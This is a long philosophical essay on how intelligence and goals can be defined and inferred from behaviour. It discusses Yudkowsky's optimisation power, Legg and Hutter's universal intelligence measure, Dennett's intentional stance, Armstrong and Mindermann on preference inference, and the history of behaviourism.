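A reader asked whether humans are so different, since we fall for economic bubbles and opaque mortgage securities much as the tiger falls for the meat. Yudkowsky answered that selling somebody a bad financial product is more like trying to outrun the tiger, because the victim has the abilities needed to fight back, if he thinks of using them. The distinction is plausible, but it depends on what the victim could have thought of, which we can't determine from the record of what he bought.

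No system has unlimited range. Yudkowsky takes the "no free lunch" theorems to rule out an intelligence that optimises in every possible universe, most of which have no structure to exploit. He describes the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes". A person's prior is a fact about her mind, the probabilities she starts from before she has any evidence, and Yudkowsky says he could describe the domain more exactly if he could write one out.

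It is also unclear how to count domains. A beaver that dams a hundred rivers might have succeeded in a hundred domains or in one. One reader proposed that the ability to map one domain onto another is what matters, because it makes a solution in one useful in the other, as with the honeycomb in the dam. This explains well how the human does it, but defining range this way would mean referring to a process in the builder's head.

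Range depends on what a system would do in situations that may never arise. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until humans reworked it. The moves from the match between Kasparov and Deep Blue don't show this difference. An observer could test for it by changing the rules, but each test would cover only one of indefinitely many possible changes.

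So a system's range depends only on its policy, which includes how it would act in situations nobody has observed. Two systems that would act alike in every possible situation have the same range, even if they work differently inside and one uses a million times as much computation as the other.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter are AI researchers who reviewed definitions of intelligence from psychology and computer science. They concluded that the common element is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this is

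Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, or strictly its policy.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, possibly with an element of chance.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
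- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 30 bits about one in a billion. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has little weight and Deep Blue does badly at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, then picks the action that looks best nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise.

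The weights are meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next, but hardly anybody would consider 58 the intelligent answer.

A sensible choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time. You get each note if you say "yes" and lose it if you say "no", so by the thirteenth note you have learned to say "yes". But the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note, and you don't know this. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore judge an agent by how it does on average, not by a single success.

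Legg and Hutter's formula does not include the agent's own preferences. The environment supplies the goal through rewards, much as a psychologist who can't explain a maze to a rat puts food at the end of it, so nobody has to infer what the agent wants. But Legg and Hutter admit that, as in animal research, a poor score may mean the agent failed either to solve the task or to discover what it was. An agent that ignores the rewards and pursues its own aim with great skill will also score badly, although Yudkowsky would call it intelligent.

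Legg and Hutter consider it a strength that the formula ignores what goes on inside the agent. They write that the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", and that it therefore applies to any system that can receive and produce information in pursuit of goals. It also places no limit on computation. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that thinks for a century before every move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately.

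Universal intelligence thus depends on the policy alone, which makes it more behavioural than the steering definition. But it depends on the whole policy, across infinitely many environments, which no finite record of behaviour can determine. Nobody can compute the environments' complexities exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that one can only approximate the measure ever more closely, so building a practical test from it "is not straightforward".

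Others doubt that these are the right environments or the right weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical system, which no computer could run in full. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want AIXI to drive your car, because it starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's self-driving system would drive better than AIXI but do worse in almost every other environment. MIRI suggests giving more weight to goals and environments that people care about, such as doing science in our solar system, than to others, such as achieving goals inside a black hole.

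### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter thought this mattered little, because any universal computer can imitate any other once given a translation program, so changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity. That may be good enough for measuring complexity, but an environment's weight halves with every added bit, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

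Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any policy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy comes as close as you like to the highest possible score. For the policy of doing nothing, they use an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives no reward ever again once the agent does something. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it carries a great deal of weight in the score.

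The same method can give a good agent a very low score. If 99.9 per cent of the weight goes to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action and rewards every other first action, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

They regard such reference machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking out the natural ones. One could require that a short program can translate between the machine and some ordinary computer, but then somebody has to say which computers are ordinary. The result means that an observer who knew how an agent would behave in every environment still couldn't calculate its score without choosing a machine. This choice is similar to choosing a baseline for optimisation power. The result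 doesn't show that all choices are equally good, and a person who used a familiar programming language as the reference machine would have little reason to expect an agent to score highly for doing nothing.

### Learning from little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. He argues that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can increase it by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

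Suppose two chess programs now play equally well, but one learned from fifty games and the other from fifty million. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, Chollet would call the first more intelligent because it needed less information to reach the same skill. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for what an agent knew beforehand, and Yudkowsky's division by resources mainly concerns computation and materials.

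The difference between the two programs doesn't show in how they play now. Someone who watched both train from the beginning could count the games each played, but someone who receives them fully trained has to ask about their history or set them a task that neither has practised. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, takes the second approach. Each puzzle gives a few solved examples made of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule. The answers are outward behaviour, but they are good evidence of learning ability only if the solver hasn't trained on very similar puzzles.

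In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) includes learning efficiency among six leading definitions but prefers another, which defines intelligence as accurate prediction combined with the ability to benefit from it. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's division of intelligence into prediction and steering.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that he had really defined power.

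Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though Britain, with many inventors like him, built an empire. Patel's practical concern is AI, where he argues that getting better at tasks such as coding is not strongly correlated with gaining power, so people shouldn't treat a scientifically brilliant AI and a power-seeking one as the same thing.

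Requiring range does little to resolve his objection. A dictator who knows nothing about hydraulics, music or medicine can still order people to build a dam, compose a symphony and cure his gout, so to someone who sees only the results, command over an economy looks much like cross-domain ability.

Efficiency is a better measure. Yudkowsky already separates the two ideas that Patel accuses people of conflating, since he says that the one with more resources will usually win when two equal intelligences compete. Stalin in 1945 had an army of millions and an industrial economy, and counting these as his resources reduces his score enormously. But he came from a poor family in Georgia, and if we count only what he had as a young man, he looks extremely efficient. The efficiency condition doesn't specify the point from which we should count someone's resources.

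Part of Stalin's success may have been luck. If a million people want supreme power and a lottery decides who gets it, the winner scores about 20 bits, like the best of the million antennas, if we ignore everyone who lost. Much of the credit also belongs to other people. A reader of *Optimization* remarked that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he could probably build only a litter. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation processes and not just optimisers, since building a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science. Similarly, the Soviet state produced many of the outcomes that people credit to Stalin.

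Even so, some of what Patel calls power should count as intelligence on the steering definition, because winning people's trust and judging whom to frighten are ways of steering the future through other people. One of Patel's readers asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president, and pointed out that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if charisma and a taste for risk matter too. A commenter on a repost of Patel's essay added that a brilliant physicist may be an idiot about social matters.

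The objection would still be serious if the definition regularly rated powerful people as more intelligent than clever ones. Chen borrows a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific concept may differ from the everyday one it replaces, as the zoologist's "fish" excludes whales, but should still fit most of the cases in which people used the old word. A definition that equated intelligence with rank would not meet that standard.

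The best answer to Patel is to compare people on equal terms, as Yudkowsky's partial ordering does. We would give Stalin and Trevithick the same modest means, put them in a series of unfamiliar situations, and see how well each gets what he wants. Legg and Hutter's formula partly does this, because an agent enters every environment with only what that environment provides, so Patel's objection applies much more to their one-sentence definition than to their mathematics. But nobody ran such a trial on Stalin, and even from a complete record of what he did while he controlled the Soviet Union, we could not tell how he would have managed without it.

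## Inferring preferences from behaviour

A fair contest between Stalin and Trevithick would show which of them is better at getting what he wants, but only if the judge knows what each man wants. If the contestant is a black box, the judge may have to infer its preferences from its behaviour.

Any behaviour fits a huge number of preference rankings. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking string of heads and tails, one of 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible strings. If a mind wanted exactly this string, it has hit a one-in-a-billion target and scores 30 bits. But we could suppose such a mind for any string that came up, so we can always interpret an ordinary coin as an excellent optimiser.

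### When a goal shortens the description

Yudkowsky borrows his remedy from minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor. To compare hypotheses, you imagine sending a message that states a hypothesis and then gives the details of your observations that the hypothesis leaves open. The best hypothesis makes the whole message shortest. So you should posit a mind only if describing its wants and its power adds fewer bits to the message than it removes elsewhere.

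Explaining the 30 coin flips by a mind's preferences makes the description longer. Reporting the flips one at a time takes 30 bits. If you say instead that a mind wanted this string and had the power to get it, you no longer need to report the flips, but you need 30 bits to name the string and more to mention the mind.

Now suppose the same string of 30 flips comes up ten days in a row. Reporting all 300 flips takes 300 bits, but describing them as the work of a mind with a fixed wish might take 40. In Yudkowsky's account, we use some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. The hypothesis is useful to the extent that it predicts more than the evidence we used to form it.

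But you could also say that the coin repeats itself every 30 flips, which is just as short and doesn't assume a mind. Yudkowsky therefore adds the condition that there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimisation. He points out that if a coin always lands heads, you gain nothing by adding that it wants to.

He thinks describing a system by its goals is most useful when people can disturb the system and still predict the ending but not the steps, as in Kasparov's games. A sheepdog is another example. Fifty flocks will each scatter differently, and a list of everything the dog did would be very long. "It wants the sheep in the pen" is short, and it lets us predict how nearly every run ends and gives us a fair idea of which way the dog will go when a ewe bolts to the left. "The sheep always end up in the pen" is just as short but lets us predict only the ending.

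An observer can't apply this test with a record of behaviour alone. She also needs a language for measuring the length of the descriptions, and a strange enough language could make any hypothesis look short, much as a strange reference machine could give any agent a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure. She also has to know which mechanical descriptions are available. If she opens the coin-flipping machine and finds a drum with 30 pins on it, she will stop attributing a mind to the machine, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

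### The intentional stance

Yudkowsky presents his criterion as a test of when to take the intentional stance, which is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. You work out what the system ought to believe, given its position and its senses, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then you predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which you predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which you assume that a thing will work as its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock.

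*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A Go-playing neural network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description. This applies even to the part of the program AlphaGo that picks a move straight from the position without searching ahead.

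The best stance can also depend on the observer's purpose. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, gives the example of a house thermostat. The residents do best to think of it as having a goal, while a technician repairing it should think about its mechanism.

One objection is that Dennett makes minds a matter of interpretation. If the thermostat has a goal for the resident and none for the technician, perhaps the resident also has goals only for some observers, and nobody really wants anything. Dennett replied in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. He illustrated this with pictures of regular black and white blocks, adding a different amount of random noise to each picture.

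Suppose such a picture has 900 dots and a random tenth of them break the pattern. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the pattern and then identifying the exceptions takes about 420 bits, plus a few for the pattern. If half the dots break it, there is no saving and no pattern. On this view, desires are patterns in behaviour, and people can choose whether to look for them but not whether looking will be useful.

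Dennett accepted that two people might describe the same noisy picture differently, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Similarly, they might attribute different desires to the same person and predict that person's behaviour equally well. He thought there need be no deeper fact about which of them was right.

Dennett and Yudkowsky emphasise different things about very powerful observers. Yudkowsky writes that a powerful enough mind might not need the intentional stance towards humans, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine. Dennett had imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. He argued that they would still miss something real, namely that the broker could have placed the same order through countless other movements of the hand or mouth, with the same effect on the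 market. The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky is discussing when it is useful to posit a goal, not whether an observer who never posits one would overlook something.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They consider two families of hypotheses about a system. A device is a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and a planner, so it works out which actions serve the goal best and usually takes one of them. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives each family a probability of ½. Bayes' rule then gives

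P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agents would have behaved in the observed way, and D is the same average for the devices. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's criterion, because a hypothesis that makes the behaviour more probable also allows a shorter message.

The experiments take place in a maze of square cells containing four coloured balloons. A triangle moves through the maze up, down, left or right. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible situations. Devices can make errors, but one that never does picks one of four moves for each situation, so there are 4²⁴ error-free devices, or about 280 trillion. An agent knows the map and wants to reach one of the four balloons. It sometimes takes a worse step than the best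 available, and the calculation averages over every possible error rate.

The experimenters moved the triangle in six ways. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Favoured family | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
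| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

(For the triangle that turned at walls, the paper prints two figures that disagree, and the table uses the lower.)

The clumsy trip to a balloon is better evidence of an agent than the direct one. The clumsy route was long and hard to produce without aiming at something, which outweighed its wasted steps, whereas a device could easily produce a route as short and simple as the direct one.

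These verdicts depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because agents can switch goals in the calculation for that run. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to one. You might also say that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, but that hypothesis isn't in the calculation because avoiding walls isn't one of the four goals.

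The observer must also choose between the two families even if neither fits well. Giving each direction a probability of a quarter fits the random walk better than the average of either family does, yet the calculation still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device.

Widening the families creates a different problem. Suppose the devices include every rule that a computer could follow, weighted by the length of its program. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so any agent is also a device, whose program is longer by the fixed length of the planner. However much behaviour is observed, it can then favour agents only up to a limit set by that extra length. Giving slow programs less weight loosens this limit, but the calculation doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising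 agents to compensate. They accept that the result is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### One system, many interpretations

Others have asked how many interpretations a system allows. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look for consistency instead of better predictions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting for reward without seeing the whole state of the world.) Their observer knows the machine's internal states and assigns beliefs to each one. The interpretation is consistent if these beliefs change with each input as Bayes' rule requires, and if the machine always takes the best action given those beliefs.

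In one of their examples, the machine's whole internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives one output if the number is below about 0.119 and another if it is higher. If you interpret the number as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1, the machine is solving a known decision problem perfectly. But the hidden variable need not exist. The machine's beliefs can be consistent and completely wrong, so even an observer who can see its internal state may attribute to it beliefs about things that don't exist.

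*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts from a system's complete policy and ignores its internal states. An observer looks for a goal and an environment in which this policy gives the best possible chance of reaching the goal at least once. The environment represents what the system believes about the world, and need not resemble the real one. The paper finds that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial.

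If the system is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random, its policy can be interpreted as the only best one. The interpretation is that the system believes any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. A rock, for example, counts as perfectly rational if we interpret it as believing that moving would be fatal. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves this result and its converse. A policy that involves chance is never the only best one, because it mixes deterministic policies that would do equally well.

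McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and they cite *Agents and Devices* as such an attempt. The theorem shows that being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from anything else, but the grid-world calculation didn't rely on that criterion. It allowed only four goals and fixed the environment in advance, which excluded a rock-like belief that any other movement would be fatal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever help to explain a real agent, and they admit that their framework can't yet be used to judge which interpretations are better than others.

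One of their examples shows that different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. After its first step, there is a 90 per cent chance that it has succeeded and is in room X, where pressing A would bring a second success, and a 10 per cent chance that it has failed and is in room Y, where only B brings success. It can't tell which room it is in. It should press B, because its choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded. An observer who sees it press B may conclude that it believes it is in Y, when it may instead think it is probably in X and have no use for a second success.

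### Does everything maximise something?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects consistent choices with a utility function, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that it doesn't help an observer infer a system's preferences, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function gives an action a utility of 1 if the system's policy would take it after everything that has happened so far, and 0 if it wouldn't, so the system always gets the maximum. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches.

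*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents Shah's argument as resting on two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Being able to describe a system as maximising a utility function therefore doesn't show that it has goals. The comment accepts this but says that Shah misses an important connection between goals and the theorem. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also says that he is broadly right, but that the issue is more complicated than he suggests.

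The theorem does have content. It concerns choices between gambles and requires four things of them:

- For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferable.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

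If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For example, if a chess player is indifferent between a certain draw and a 70 per cent chance of winning (with a loss otherwise), and we set a win at 1 and a loss at 0, her utility for a draw must be 0.7. An observer can therefore learn more from her choices than the order in which she ranks the outcomes.

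But the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. Suppose a woman pays a penny to swap her tea for coffee, another to swap the coffee for juice, and a third to swap the juice for tea. If the outcomes are just the drinks and her money, she has ended up with the drink she started with and three pennies less, and no utility function that values money fits her choices. If the outcomes are whole histories, she may prefer histories in which she makes those three swaps. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts) makes the general point that a utility function can rank whatever history actually happened above all others.

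An observer can therefore learn something from the theorem only after deciding which differences between histories matter to the system. Yudkowsky's coin example raises the same problem, since assigning the system a utility function that rewards exactly what it did is like supposing that a mind wanted exactly those 30 flips. His remedy also partly works here. Saying that the twitching creature wants to make each twitch doesn't shorten the description of what it will do in every situation, so the utility function explains nothing.

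### Wanting the opposite and failing

The chess player's 0.7 depends on a belief as well as a desire. If she thinks the supposed 70 per cent chance is really 50 per cent, her indifference means a draw is worth 0.5 to her. Behaviour reveals what someone wants only if you know what they believe, and it reveals what they believe only if you know what they want, as the philosophers Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm each argued in books published in 1957. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or he may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues do not assume that an observer can infer a system's preferences from its choices, an assumption economists sometimes make under the name of revealed preference.

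Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that the observer may not know how well the system plans. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers a reward function, which scores how desirable each action is in each situation. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which includes all the person's skills and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees the policy and has to recover both parts.

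Several pairs always fit:

- A reasonably sensible planner with the reward function R.
- The opposite planner with −R. This planner treats every reward function as a sensible one would treat its negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the policy is the same.
- A planner that ignores rewards and follows the observed policy regardless, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

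Kasparov, for example, might have become world chess champion because he wanted to win and played well, or because he wanted to lose and was consistently wrong about how to do it.

Occam's razor doesn't rule out the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. If a pair fits, running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The zero-reward pair and the pair that rewards whatever the policy does can each be built from the policy with only a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Changing both signs also takes only a few instructions, so the pair with −R is about as simple as the one with R.

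These results assume a programming language in which such changes are easy to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider correct for a human is more complicated than the strange ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair would have to specify how much of each offer for chocolate came from liking it and how much from the number. They argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, partly because judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person on different occasions. Their case for this is plausible but not a proof, and the problem with −R doesn't depend on it.

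This is a problem for Yudkowsky's method, which infers a mind's preferences first and its power afterwards. Reversing a ranking can reduce a high score to almost nothing. Choosing the ranking on which the system scores well is natural, but it assumes that the system is good at getting what it wants, which is what the score was meant to measure. Yudkowsky would check the inference by seeing whether it predicts what happens next. That test can't distinguish a ranking R from its reverse, −R, because a highly competent system with one ranking and a perversely incompetent system with the other would behave identically. Dennett's method avoids the problem by assuming from the start that the system is rational.

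The choice among reward functions that fit a person's behaviour matters a great deal to anyone building a machine to help people. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy yields and the most that any policy could have yielded. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

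### The blue-minimising robot

In 2011 Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, described a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans its surroundings and fires at anything whose image is blue enough. Someone watching it destroy blue objects would probably conclude that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, to no effect, every time it enters. He concludes that the robot was only carrying out its program and was never minimising anything.

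That seems the best description, but it is not the only one that fits. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the laser can fire in 1,024 equally likely directions, one of which hits the hologram and one the projector. Yudkowsky's formula then gives the following scores for firing at the hologram:

| The robot's goal | What else we have to suppose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Less blue in the world | It takes holograms for solid objects and never learns otherwise | 0 bits |
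| Firing at blue patches | It plans well, one moment at a time | 10 bits |
| More blue in the world | It takes holograms for solid objects and picks whatever seems worst for its goal | About 0.001 bits |
| None | It follows a fixed rule | No score |

Observing the robot in more varied situations helps to reduce this kind of ambiguity. Someone who had seen it only among solid objects could not tell a desire for less blue from a habit of firing at blue objects. In the hologram room, the desire explains the robot's behaviour only if the robot also has a stubborn false belief, which makes it a worse explanation. A lens that swapped blue and yellow would make it worse still, because the robot would start destroying yellow objects. But all four descriptions can fit whatever the robot does if we are free to adjust its supposed beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows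 the person's entire policy, so there are no further situations to test. Interfering with the system's workings can provide further evidence, because the same policy can come from mechanisms that respond differently to the interference.

Another reply is to add assumptions about rationality. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

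P(action) ∝ exp(β × value),

where β is a positive number that is larger for people who make fewer mistakes. This rules out the robot that wants more blue, since the formula makes better actions more likely, never less. But it treats mistakes as random, and people repeat theirs. Someone who forgets his umbrella every morning will look like someone who enjoys the rain. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend finding weaker assumptions that still leave most of the work to the data.

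They point out that people must already share such assumptions, because we constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and we often agree. The assumptions can be reasonable even if we can't deduce them from the behaviour we use them to interpret. A beginner who loses at chess is much more likely to be bad at the game than to be skilfully losing on purpose, and we know this from our general knowledge of people, beginners and chess.

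The remaining reply is that an observer who wants only to predict what a system will do doesn't need to choose between descriptions. All four descriptions of the robot, when complete, predict the same shots, so she can use whichever is easiest. This is a good defence of the intentional stance as a tool for prediction, but not of the measure of intelligence, because the same shot at the hologram scores 10 bits or zero depending on the goal she picks.

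## What behaviourists claimed and what the definition shares with them

A behaviourist could reply that the robot in the hologram room has no hidden goal for an observer to get wrong. But behaviourists had several reasons for making such claims, and only some would suit someone who accepts the steering definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* starts with a loose sense of the word, taken from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which a behaviourist is anyone who insists on testing claims about minds against behaviour. If a man would act exactly the same whether or not he believed it was raining, nobody has grounds for attributing the belief to him. *Behaviorism* describes this loose sense as not very exciting. Yudkowsky could accept its requirement, since he checks his belief about Kasparov against how the game ends.

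Strict behaviourists go further. Some claim that psychology should study only behaviour, some that inner states have no place in explanations of behaviour, and some that statements about minds are really statements about behaviour. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### A psychology without consciousness

In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, the American psychologist John B. Watson (1913) called psychology "a purely objective experimental branch of natural science" whose goal is to predict and control behaviour. He rejected introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own sensations and feelings. When a psychologist couldn't find the right number of degrees of clearness in his own attention, his colleagues said he was bad at introspecting, whereas people suspect the apparatus when a physicist can't repeat a colleague's result. Psychologists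 also couldn't agree whether there were four sensations of colour or an enormous number.

Watson preferred the method he had used to study some unfamiliar birds on the Tortugas islands. He watched the group, then individuals, and reared some chicks himself to separate habits from inherited behaviour. He found he could partly control the adults by using their nests and eggs as stimuli. He wrote that he would have studied an educated European in the same way, though it would have taken several lifetimes.

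Watson's behaviourism includes a claim about what scientists should investigate, and the steering definition doesn't imply it. A person can define intelligence by steering and still scan chess players' brains or ask them what they are thinking. Neither Watson nor the definition uses human beings as the standard. But Watson wanted to predict the response from the stimulus, and a complete psychology of that kind would predict Kasparov's next move in any position. Yudkowsky instead asked how he could predict that Kasparov would win when he couldn't predict Kasparov's moves.

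### Skinner and the middle link

B. F. Skinner made the second claim, about explanation. In his typical experiment, a hungry rat gets food when it presses a lever while a light is on, and it comes to press the lever more often when the light is on. Skinner calls the food a reinforcement and explains the pressing by the rat's history of reinforcement, without mentioning anything the rat believes or wants.

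In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner accepted that inner states exist but called them "not relevant in a functional analysis", meaning an account of how behaviour depends on the environment. His example was a man who goes without water, becomes thirsty, and drinks. He argued that if lack of water produces thirst according to a law, and thirst produces drinking according to a law, then a law must also connect the lack of water directly to the drinking. Information about the thirst might help to explain that law but couldn't change it.

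Skinner also regarded thinking as behaviour that happens inside the skin. On his view, someone who explains a person's actions by their thoughts has explained one piece of behaviour by another, and still has to explain the thoughts.

The argument about the chain is valid, but it doesn't show that anybody could state the law connecting the first link to the third without describing the second. A chess program's moves depend only on the position, yet the only manageable way to state the rule may be to describe how the program searches. People respond to a thing as they take it to be, which makes such a law difficult to state for them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who has repeatedly been rewarded for pointing at ice cream still won't point if he doesn't recognise it as ice cream, or if he wants to hide it from somebody.

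Skinner wrote that the organism "cannot adequately be treated simply as a black box", but he left its contents to neuroscience. He denied that psychologists needed those contents to explain behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he tightened the earlier restrictions to exclude physiological processes as well as inward experience.

The steering definition conflicts with Skinner here. Yudkowsky explains the graduate student's advantage over evolution by how she thinks, and his condition on resources includes the computing done in the middle link.

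### What a toothache means

The German philosopher Carl Hempel made the third claim, about meaning. He was one of the logical positivists, who held that the meaning of a statement consists of the observations that would verify it. In *The Logical Analysis of Psychology*, which appeared in English in 1949, he argued that we can translate every meaningful statement in psychology into one that contains no psychological concepts.

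Hempel wanted to translate sentences such as "Paul has a toothache" into physical terms. His translation includes Paul's behaviour. Paul weeps, makes certain gestures, and answers "I have a toothache" if asked what is wrong. But it also includes physical facts about the inside of Paul's body, including the decayed tooth that a dentist would find and changes in his blood pressure and nervous system.

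The reader who asked Yudkowsky about behaviourism needed the premise that a property is nothing more than what an observer can measure. Hempel's theory of meaning comes close to that premise, but Hempel would have counted the source code among the facts that could verify a claim about the system, and the reader's observer cannot see the source code. So the reader's conclusion doesn't follow even if we accept Hempel's theory.

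The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle held a milder view. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that many mental words describe dispositions, as "brittle" describes what a glass would do if something hit it. He imagined a drunkard at a chessboard who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck, because most of his other moves break the rules or have nothing to do with the position, and he probably wouldn't repeat it in the same position.

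Ryle's spectators are judging the drunkard's policy, as the steering definition does when it counts how many kinds of problem a system could handle.

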